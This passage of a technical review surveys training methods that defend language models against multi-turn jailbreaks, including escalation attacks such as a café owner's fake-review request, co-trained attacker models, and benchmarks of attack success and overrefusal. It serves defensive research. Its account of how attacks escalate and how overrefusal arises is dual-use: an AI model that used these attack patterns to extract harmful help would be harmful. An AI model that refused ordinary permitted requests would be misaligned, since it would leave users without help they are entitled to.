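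On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of He and colleagues' own attack fell from 87.84% to 9.43%, and that of ActorAttack fell from 47.17% to 15.72%. SafeMTData did better against ActorAttack, at 3.14%, but worse against their own attack, at 28.30%. The harmless-looking turns contributed little, since leaving them out raised the average success rate over three attacks only from 9.01% to 9.64%, or three more successes in 477 attempts (159 goals per attack). Helpful but bounded replies might avoid needless refusals, but He and colleagues tested general ability and did not measure overrefusal.

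Researchers have also begun to build such data for models that handle images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) introduced MINT-Safe, a training set of 11,270 dialogues, each with several images, plus 500 single questions with refusals.

### Training a second model to read the dialogue

Dialogue data can also train a small model that monitors the conversation and sends warnings to the chat model. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this method STREAM in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. They collected 2,177 attack dialogues with GPT-4-series models. Human annotators, who knew the attacker's goal from the start, marked each turn for signs of an attack, chose among 37 categories of harm and rated severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning that would lead to each human label.

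Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on these explanations to act as a moderator. The moderator reads the conversation so far and, if it detects a harmful aim, adds a warning to the user's latest message. The chat model then either answers or refuses. The method doesn't require retraining the chat model, so it also works with commercial models whose parameters are private.

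With GPT-4.1, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 83.3% to 40.7%. The paper's headline reduction of 51.2% is relative to the starting rate. The same small model without the dialogue training reduced the average only to 79.3%, so the training data clearly mattered. The average fell less for o4-mini (84.7% to 58.0%) and for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model (80.7% to 57.3%).

The results behind GPT-4.1's average varied widely by attack. Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18% and ActorAttack's from 62% to 14%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 100% to 90%. The training dialogues came from ActorAttack and a related method, so the moderator did badly against the attack that differed most from its examples. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also dropped from 91.3% to 87.2%. This suggests that some warnings interfered with harmless questions, although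 the main results do not include a test of overrefusal.

### Deciding which turn was at fault

In supervised training, someone has already marked the turn at which the model should refuse. In reinforcement learning over dialogues, the model writes every reply itself, and the trainer has to decide how much each one contributed to the outcome, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

In a shortened, four-turn version of the café owner's conversation, the model declines to write fake reviews, then explains what customers praise, then writes a "sample" review for staff, and finally writes the rest. A judge gives the finished conversation a reward of −1. If the trainer applies that reward to every turn, the original refusal receives the same penalty as the fake reviews.

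A common remedy is to score each reply and apply the discounted return from TRACE to turns instead of tokens. The credit for turn $t$ is $G_t=r_t+\gamma G_{t+1}$, where $r_t$ is its reward and $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and a judge who has read the whole conversation gives +1 to each of the first two replies and −1 to each of the last two.

| Model's reply | End reward only | End reward, discounted | Reward at this turn | Per-turn rewards, discounted |
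|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the fake reviews | −1 | −0.125 | +1 | +1.125 |
| Explains what customers praise | −1 | −0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Writes the "sample" review | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Writes the remaining reviews | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Discounting the end reward shifts blame towards later turns but still punishes the refusal, because the discount depends only on a turn's position. Adding the per-turn rewards gives the two good replies positive credit and puts the most blame on the third, where the model gave in.

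The choice of discount affects overrefusal. At $\gamma=0.9$, the credit for explaining what customers praise falls to −0.71, and training would push the model away from a good answer because of what the user did later. In this example, the credit is negative for any discount above about 0.62. Training also depends on the judge. If the judge mistook the sample review for an innocent request and gave it +1, the credit for that turn at $\gamma=0.5$ would be +0.5, and training would encourage the mistake.

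A reward given only at the end of a conversation can still work with enough data. Harmless answers also appear in conversations that end well, so their undeserved penalties tend to cancel out over many conversations. With fewer conversations, the training signal is noisy.

Guo and colleagues find the responsible turn by comparison, without having to score each turn. Their method, MTSA, works as follows:

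1. An attacker model and the defender hold a conversation of up to five turns.
2. At a turn where the defender's reply was harmful, the method obtains a second, safer reply to the same history. In the first round of training, a safety prompt helps the model rewrite its reply. Later, the defender produces the alternatives unaided.
3. The conversation continues separately from each reply, and a reward model scores both endings for safety and helpfulness.
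4. Training makes the reply with the better ending more likely relative to the other.

For replies $a$ and $b$ with final rewards $R_a$ and $R_b$, the loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}\right]-(R_a-R_b)\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the change. Suppose that declining the sample review leads to an ending worth +1 and writing it leads to −1. With $\eta=0.5$, the loss reaches zero when the odds of declining, relative to writing, have risen by a factor of $e\approx2.7$. If two ways of explaining what customers praise both led to −1, the difference would be zero and training would leave their relative odds alone. The harmless turn escapes blame without anyone having to judge it. The weakness is that one continuation is a noisy measure of a reply, because a good reply can precede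 a bad ending by chance.

### Whether finer credit helps the defender

MTSA looks effective in its own tests. The attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% after three rounds on Zephyr-7B, and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B. The success rate of ActorAttack, which was not used in training, fell from 43.5% to 12.5% on Zephyr. Generating the extra continuations meant processing about a fifth more tokens than training on the last turn alone. The effect on overrefusal is unclear, because the results table shows false refusals on XSTest falling from 28.3% to 23.1% on Zephyr, but the text reports a 5.62% increase.

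Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, also train on turns before the harmful one. They explore many possible continuations of a conversation and measure how often each turn leads to a successful attack. Turns that pass a threshold are added to the training data, each paired with a safer version of the model's reply. On Llama-3-8B, their own attack succeeded 36.0% of the time before training, 3.5% after ordinary DPO and 1.5% after their method, MUSE-D. The gap between DPO and MUSE-D was larger for ActorAttack on Qwen2.5-7B, where the success rate fell from 57.0% to 38.5% with DPO and to 14.5% with MUSE-D.

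In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position and reward only the last turn. Before each reply, their defender model writes a line about the user's intent and then decides whether to comply or refuse. In one version, the reward is 1 if the final decision matches the conversation's label as harmful or harmless and the model also gives a reply. In another, a judge scores the final reply. They argue that the earlier turns of an attack are mostly innocent and easy to handle, so rewarding them would obscure the signal from the last turn.

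The researchers trained their own method and several others on the same dialogues, half harmful and half harmless. They matched the two halves in form and length so that neither feature would reveal which dialogues were harmful.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks succeeding | Llama-3.1-8B: safe prompts refused | Qwen3-8B: attacks succeeding | Qwen3-8B: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
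| None | 40.1% | 10.0% | 53.9% | 7.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.1% | 14.0% | 40.1% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 30.6% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 30.8% | 10.8% | 15.2% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 32.8% | 8.4% | 14.3% | 20.4% |
| X-Boundary | 13.7% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend, rule as reward | 9.6% | 20.4% | 6.6% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, judge as reward | 7.1% | 21.6% | 12.4% | 16.8% |

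*Attack success is the average over five safety tests, converted from the safe rates that Ma, Liu and colleagues report. The refused prompts are from XSTest.*

MTSA's future rewards gave no advantage over ordinary DPO on Llama. On Qwen they lowered attack success by 4.6 points but raised refusals of safe prompts by 12.4 points. MUSE-D had lower attack success than DPO on Qwen and refused fewer safe prompts, but it was slightly easier to attack on Llama. Ma, Liu and colleagues had to change the settings of all four methods before any improved Qwen, but they kept the published settings on Llama, so the methods might have done better there with more tuning. MTSA was also trained on the shared dialogues in this comparison, without an attacker that adapts to it.

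Ma, Liu and colleagues also tried spreading the final reward over all the turns. This made the model easier to attack, though it also refused fewer harmless requests. The result counts against the crude scheme in the first column of the café example, but the experiment did not test per-turn judging or MTSA's comparison of endings. Rewarding the last turn also suits their data, in which the harmful request always comes last, whereas the café owner already has one fake review by the third turn.

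So far, the evidence for training on dialogues is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of dividing the credit. Even the best of these defenders have clear limits. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful intents. The Llama defender trained with the rule failed on only 3.4% of a sample of 500 of these attacks, but it failed on 41.5% of attacks written by human testers.

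### The trouble with recorded dialogues

Ma, Xu and colleagues object that retraining on a fixed collection can't cover all the paths an adaptive attacker might take. Rahman and colleagues' tests support this objection. Against a Llama-3-8B model trained on SafeMTData, ActorAttack succeeded on 21.4% of goals and Crescendo on 12.0%, but X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%.

Recorded dialogues also contain the replies of the model that was attacked, which may differ from those of the model being trained. Yan and colleagues class Llama-3-8B as in-distribution for their training data and two other models as out-of-distribution. MUSE-D cut their attack's success rate from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. These results hint that replies from one family of models may be a poor substitute for another's.

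Replaying only the user's side solves part of this problem. In ShallowDefend's training, the defender writes a new reply at every turn, so the history contains its own replies. But if the defender refuses at the third turn, the scripted user continues as though the defender had helped, so the defender gets no practice against someone who tries a different approach after a refusal.

A more complete solution is to generate new dialogues during training. Rahman and colleagues point out that X-Teaming can produce new attacks on demand. MTSA already works this way. In each of its three rounds, it draws 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts and holds new conversations with the current defender. Against the final version of the attacker, Zephyr's failure rate fell from 74.5% to 42.5% after the first round, 30.5% after the second and 23.5% after the third, so the later rounds continued to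 help.

Fresh dialogues keep up with changes in the defender, but their variety is limited by the attacker that generates them. Guo and colleagues update their attacker each round and reward it for diversity, yet they acknowledge that its dialogues still depend on hand-made templates and can't go beyond what the initial examples cover.

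## The case for training attacker and defender together

Researchers who favour co-training want an attacker that isn't limited to hand-made templates and keeps searching for as long as the defender keeps learning. Once the defender learns to refuse one kind of attack, that attack stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice, in which developers patch weaknesses after someone has found them and so are always behind. Their method, Self-RedTeam, appeared in 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They prove that this kind of training would produce a defender that no prompt can beat if the training reached its ideal end point.

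### The game and its rewards

An attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, and a defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y$. A judge gives the defender a reward $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1, and the attacker receives the opposite amount, which makes the game zero-sum. Training looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The defender pushes the average reward up and the attacker pushes it down.

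In practice, the attacker starts from a plain request, called a seed, and rewrites it. A judge then labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its reply and another for refusing or answering correctly. If both amounts are 1, the totals are as follows:

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
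|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful reply | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gains by obtaining harmful help or by provoking a false refusal, so it receives both harmful and harmless seeds and tries to make the harmless ones look suspicious. A defender that refused everything would give up two points on each harmless seed.

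Two rewards in the table are less desirable. A safe alternative to a harmful request earns less than a flat refusal, whereas OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 favoured the safe alternative. And if the judge mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, harmful help earns 0, the same as refusing. Liu and colleagues partly guard against this by reducing the attacker's reward when the judge's label for the rewritten prompt differs from the seed prompt's label.

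### Why no prompt should beat the defender at equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For the proof, Liu and colleagues assume that an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe reply earns at least 0. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still drew an unsafe reply.

1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1.
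2. The attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's average reward must be −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and average 0. Since it could do better by changing strategy, this wasn't an equilibrium after all.

Because a language model samples its replies, the same steps show only that its average reward on each prompt isn't negative. Suppose there is a prompt the attacker never sends, to which the defender would give a useful answer (+1) 60% of the time and an unsafe one (−1) 40% of the time, for an average of +0.2. If the defender averages 0 on the prompts the attacker sends, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this one, and the unsafe replies remain at equilibrium.

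Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap with a stricter definition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. They assume that each prompt has some fallback reply worth at least 0, so the best reply must also be worth at least 0. Giving a worse reply even some of the time would lower the defender's average, so every reply it might give must be worth the maximum for that prompt, and therefore at least 0.

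The stricter definition, subgame perfection, also rules out a defender that refuses everything, provided that answering a harmless prompt earns more than refusing it. Liu and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this defender out, because it guarantees only that rewards aren't negative, and under the proof's assumptions a defender that always refuses never earns less than 0. Such a defender can even be at equilibrium in their idealised game. If the attacker only ever sends a request that deserves refusal, the defender would gain nothing from being willing to answer harmless ones.

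### When the same words can come from two users

Both theorems assume that the reward depends only on the prompt the defender sees and its reply, but in MAGIC's training the refusal reward also depends on the seed, which the defender never sees. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues also judge replies against the seed in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), and they observe that an ideal defender would need to know the seed.

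The café owner's case shows how much this matters. Let the attacker play either a dishonest owner, who wants sample reviews to post online, or an honest one, who wants them for staff training. Both send the same message, and the judge knows which owner sent it. With the rewards from the table above, the defender earns:

| | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest owner | +2 | −2 |
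| Honest owner | 0 | +2 |

A defender that always refuses scores 0 when the attacker plays the honest owner, and one that always answers scores −2 when the attacker plays the dishonest owner. The defender can do better by mixing refusals and answers. If it refuses with probability $p$, it averages $4p-2$ against the dishonest owner and $2-2p$ against the honest one. These are equal at $p=2/3$, where the defender averages 2/3 whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best mix is to play the dishonest owner a third of the time.

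This equilibrium has an average reward well above zero, yet the defender helps a third of the dishonest owners and refuses two thirds of the honest ones. Changing the rewards doesn't help much. If the reward for harmlessness rises from 1 to 3, the defender refuses 80% of both groups, so it helps fewer dishonest owners but turns away more honest ones. The two error rates always add up to 100% because the defender can't treat the owners differently. It can reduce both errors only if it has other information to distinguish the owners, such as what each said earlier in the conversation.

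Liu and colleagues face a version of this problem when they connect their theorem to their training. They treat the additional rewards as rules about which strategies are allowed, and one rule forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts. But step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof still works if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, but this in effect assumes a defender that can already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

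### From the proofs to a trained model

"Safe" in these theorems means that the judge gave a reward of at least 0, so an equilibrium defender can freely produce any kind of harm the judge misses. Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the choice of judge by retraining Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. The new defender did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures. This suggests that the measured gains aren't specific to WildGuard, though both classifiers may miss the same kinds of harm.

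Training may also never reach an equilibrium. In the café game, a defender that mostly refuses gives the attacker a reason to play the honest owner. The defender then learns to answer, the attacker goes back to playing the dishonest owner, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's replies to its own attacker became almost 100% harmless, but the five models they trained still gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of the adversarial requests in WildJailbreak. At equilibrium no prompt would draw a harmful reply, so these models had not reached one.

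Finally, the proofs cover one prompt and one reply, and only a weaker result extends to conversations. At any point in a conversation, the defender could refuse everything that follows and earn at least 0, so its expected total reward over the remaining turns can't be negative at a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But this doesn't rule out an unsafe reply that leads to higher rewards later. The judge would also have to score each reply given the whole conversation so far.

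### A population of opponents and a cap on false refusals

Robust reinforcement learning, which trains systems to perform well under the worst conditions they may meet, offers a remedy for chasing in circles. A developer can keep several attackers, including older versions, and train the defender against all of them:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\min_{i=1,\dots,K}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{A,i},\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

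The inner minimum selects whichever of the $K$ attackers currently does best. If three attackers succeed 2%, 5% and 40% of the time, the objective focuses on the one at 40% rather than the average of about 16%. Older attackers stay in the pool, so the defender can't safely forget how to resist them.

OpenAI reversed this setup in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training one attacker against a varied group of defenders with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. The attacker could test drafts on a defender before submitting a final attack, and each defender earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Earlier runs with one defender had often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow set of attacks.

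In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. This is good evidence for co-training at scale, but it mostly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on attempts to obtain forbidden content.

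A developer can also cap false refusals instead of giving them a fixed price. With $S(\pi_D)$ as the defender's average safety reward and $F(\pi_D)$ as its rate of false refusals, the aim is to maximise $S$ while keeping $F$ at or below a limit $d$. The usual method turns the limit into an adjustable penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\xi\ge 0}\;S(\pi_D)-\xi\left(F(\pi_D)-d\right),\qquad \xi\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\xi+\eta\left(F(\pi_D)-d\right)\right).$$

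Suppose the limit is 2% and the step size $\eta$ is 10. If the defender wrongly refuses 6% of harmless prompts, the penalty $\xi$ rises by 0.4. If the rate later falls to 1%, the penalty drops by 0.1. The penalty keeps rising until the defender meets the limit, whereas a fixed penalty can let the defender keep making false refusals in exchange for safety.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to a language model the other way round, maximising helpfulness while capping harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the theory guarantees the limit only for an average of the models produced during training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't practical. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the model exceeds the limit. Even then, the limit holds only on average across replies, so a defender could meet a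 2% cap on refusals overall and still refuse 30% of honest questions about chemistry, if those are rare in the test set.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO, the four co-training systems with the most detailed results, discourage false refusals with fixed rewards or preferences, not with a penalty that is adjusted during training.

### Four systems

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. An instruction assigns its role, and it reasons privately before each move. Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. Because the two roles have opposite rewards, the researchers compare each sample's reward with the average for its role before updating the shared parameters, and they found this step critical. They also mix in ordinary supervised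 examples. Without these, self-play training cut Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality, from 36.9% to 21.0%.

Paulus and colleagues object to the shared model. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, therefore trains two separate models. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge then picks the better of each pair, since judges tend to be more reliable at comparing two replies than at scoring one. The defender trains on the DPO loss,

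$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{better}})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{better}})}{\pi(y_{\text{worse}})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worse}})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The attacker has a matching loss for its two prompts.

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train the attacker to elicit a compliant answer on a harmful seed and a deflection on a harmless one. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker that earned the opposite of the defender's reward could succeed by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning always ranks below one that preserves it. Both models generate their training text from a moving average of their recent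 parameters, so neither is trained against every abrupt change in the other. A run could last 48 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type for Self-RedTeam.

MAGIC also uses two models, but updates them in turns. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful prompts, so they first fine-tuned the attacker on reasoned examples of 20 rewriting strategies. They then freeze the attacker while the defender writes several replies to each attack, and freeze the defender while the attacker writes several versions of each prompt. The learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each sample with others in the same group:

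$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If three of four replies to an attack earn +2 and the fourth earns −2, the three each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training makes the three more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from that attack.

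MAGIC's rewards don't depend on whether the attacker's prompt keeps the intent of the seed prompt. An attacker could turn a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, and the defender would lose the refusal reward if it correctly answered that prompt.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft present AdvGRPO, which alternates between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. It starts with an attacker already trained against GPT-4.1, because a defender soon learns to deflect a weak attacker. The defender's replies then all earn similar rewards, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a strong attacker. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to stop refusing succeeded on 25.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 with single messages, whereas the AdvGRPO attacker built on the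 same model succeeded on 79.5%.

AdvGRPO also handles multiple rewards differently. The attacker gets one score for how far the defender's reply meets the harmful goal and another for the quality of its own prompt. Adding the scores first can drown out the one that varies less. Here is an invented group of four attacks, with equal weights:

| Attack | Goal score | Prompt score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
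|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +0.99 | +0.42 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.99 | +0.42 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | −0.77 | +0.73 |

*The last column leaves out a final rescaling across the whole training batch.*

Only attack D made any progress towards the goal. Adding the scores before normalising them would train the attacker away from D, while normalising each score separately makes D the most favoured of the four attacks.

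AdvGRPO rewards its defender with 1 minus the goal score on harmful requests and with a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The harmless requests reach the defender unchanged, so AdvGRPO's attacker, unlike the other three, gets no reward for provoking a false refusal.

### Results against fixed attacks

All four teams trained a defender from Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on fixed collections of adversarial prompts. They used HarmBench, WildJailbreak, WildGuardTest and DAN, a collection of prompts that people had shared online for getting round refusals.

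| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 30.3% → 17.9% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 38.6% → 1.2% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 36.5% → 2.3% |
| AdvGRPO | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 23.7% → 1.7% |

*Attack success rates before and after training, from each system's own developers. The AdvGRPO row is for its 14-billion-parameter attacker.*

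Every system made the model much harder to attack, but the systems are difficult to rank because the teams measured differently. All the teams started from the same model, yet its reported HarmBench rate before training ranges from 18.8% to 36.3%, partly because they used different judges. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues also compare AdvGRPO with AdvGame and Self-RedTeam by combining their own measurements with figures copied from Paulus and colleagues.

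In their own tests of Self-RedTeam's released model on WildJailbreak, Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 41.1%, against 8.5% for AdvGame, and Wen and colleagues measured 44.2%, against 19.8% for MAGIC. The separate-model systems probably do resist these attacks better, though AdvGame also used far more compute. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC all took their training seeds from WildJailbreak's plain requests, so its adversarial prompts are not an entirely independent test.

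AdvGame was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut the attack success rate on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Paulus and colleagues compared this defender with a Llama-3-8B model trained by circuit breaking, which uses fixed examples. Circuit breaking did about equally well on HarmBench (7.3%, against AdvGame's 7.4%) and WildJailbreak (6.9% against 6.4%), worse on WildGuardTest (11.9% against 2.1%) and much better on DAN (1.0% against 42.0%). AdvGame answered more harmless prompts, but on attack success alone, co-training hasn't clearly beaten the fixed-example methods its supporters consider outdated.

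Several newer systems follow the same plan. *DACE* (2026) rewards the attacker for diversity and has the defender revisit earlier attacks. It did better than MAGIC in 23 of 27 comparisons on harmful prompts. *CHASE* (2026) trains its attacker without jailbreak templates, so the attacker has to discover strategies from reward alone. The defender, however, lost 1.92 points on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality scored out of ten.

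### How much the learning attacker contributes

These systems combine new rewards, new judges and new learning methods with an attacker that learns. To find out what the attacker's learning adds, one has to compare each system with a version in which it doesn't learn. Three of the papers did so:

| System | Starting model | Attacker doesn't learn | Attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% |
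| AdvGame | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |

*Attack success rates on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. In the third column, Liu and colleagues used stored attacks, Paulus and colleagues an attacker that had learned only the required format, and Wen and colleagues their fine-tuned attacker, frozen.*

The learning attacker helped in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC it left the defender easier to attack, though that defender refused fewer harmless prompts. The gains were uneven across benchmarks. Self-RedTeam's DAN rate was 10.4% with stored attacks and 10.6% with self-play, and AdvGame's HarmBench rate was 5.1% with the fixed attacker and 4.7% with the learning one.

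Other parts of AdvGame mattered more. Having the judge score replies one at a time, instead of comparing them, raised the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5% to 30.8%. Generating training text from the current models, instead of the moving average, raised it to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues also found GRPO unstable, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues got stable runs with it. A difference between a co-trained defender and an ordinary one can therefore reflect these choices as much as co-training.

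Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the parts of AdvGRPO by removing them one at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
| Switching roles every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
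| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

*Mean attack success rates, with the standard deviation across three runs.*

The full system has the lowest average on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN, and ties for the lowest on WildGuardTest. But three runs are few when results vary this much, and the largest gaps, about 9 and 10 points on WildJailbreak, are each only about one standard error. The spread stands out more than these gaps, because without separate normalisation or a pre-trained attacker, some runs apparently went well and others badly. The main experiment gives some further support for using a strong attacker. A 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a defender with a WildJailbreak rate of 21.2%, compared with 31.7% for a 7-billion-parameter attacker. None of these versions froze the attacker throughout, so they don't show how much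 co-training itself contributed.

### Still one message at a time

The defenders in all four sets of results learned from single messages. Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn framework, but in their experiments they got the attacker to hold longer conversations only by changing its instruction, without training it further for them.

AdvGRPO comes closest to a multi-turn game. Its attacker can train on conversations of up to five turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. Each turn is a separate training example with its own reward, and the judge also scores how well the series of messages escalates. An attacker trained this way achieved 91% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained the defenders they report only against single-turn attacks, not against the multi-turn attacker.

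*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) does apply self-play to multi-turn attacks that split up a harmful request, much as the café owner did. The trained defenders resisted more of these attacks, but in several settings they also refused more harmless requests.

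## The case for teaching the model to reason about what its answer would do

A defender model trained on thousands of attacks may have learned only how attacks tend to be worded. Some researchers think this explains both why models help with dangerous requests made in a neutral tone and why they refuse harmless ones, such as a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. These researchers would train the model to work out what its reply would let the user do, given the whole conversation. For example, the café owner has already said where the reviews will be posted, so another one would be a usable fake whatever reason the owner gives for the request.

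Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call the problem consequence-blindness. They give each request two labels. Semantic risk $s$ is 1 if the wording sounds dangerous, and outcome risk $o$ is 1 if answering would do real harm. A model that judges only by wording gets the right result when the labels agree, but it gives harmful help when $s=0,\ o=1$ and refuses harmless requests when $s=1,\ o=0$. Their benchmark, CB-Bench, has 600 requests in 150 groups of four, with one request in each group for each combination of labels.

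Among the 12 models tested, those that answered fewer harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones. Llama-3-8B answered 17.9% of the harmful requests in innocent wording but refused 64.6% of the harmless ones in alarming wording. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 68.6% and 18.5%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal representations, on requests whose two labels agreed. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when the wording suggested the opposite. So the model represents the likely outcome, but its replies don't reliably reflect it.

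### What reasoning adds to the same training requests

To train models to use that information, Wu and colleagues collected 4,000 requests and had a large reasoning model write out the consequences of answering before it replied. They made two comparison sets from the same pool of requests, one with general reasoning about safety and one with that reasoning deleted.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused |
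|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Replies without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

*Results on the CB-Bench requests whose wording and outcome disagree, from Wu and colleagues.*

Adding reasoning to safety training mainly reduced false refusals, which were 14 to 23 points lower than with the same training without reasoning. Models trained with reasoning also answered somewhat more harmful requests. Reasoning about consequences worked only slightly better than general reasoning, and the difference may be due to the larger teacher model that wrote the consequence reasoning. All the trained versions still refused at least twice as many harmless requests as the original models. Qwen did better on XSTest, where it answered 70.6%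 of the safe prompts after training on consequences, up from 65.6%.

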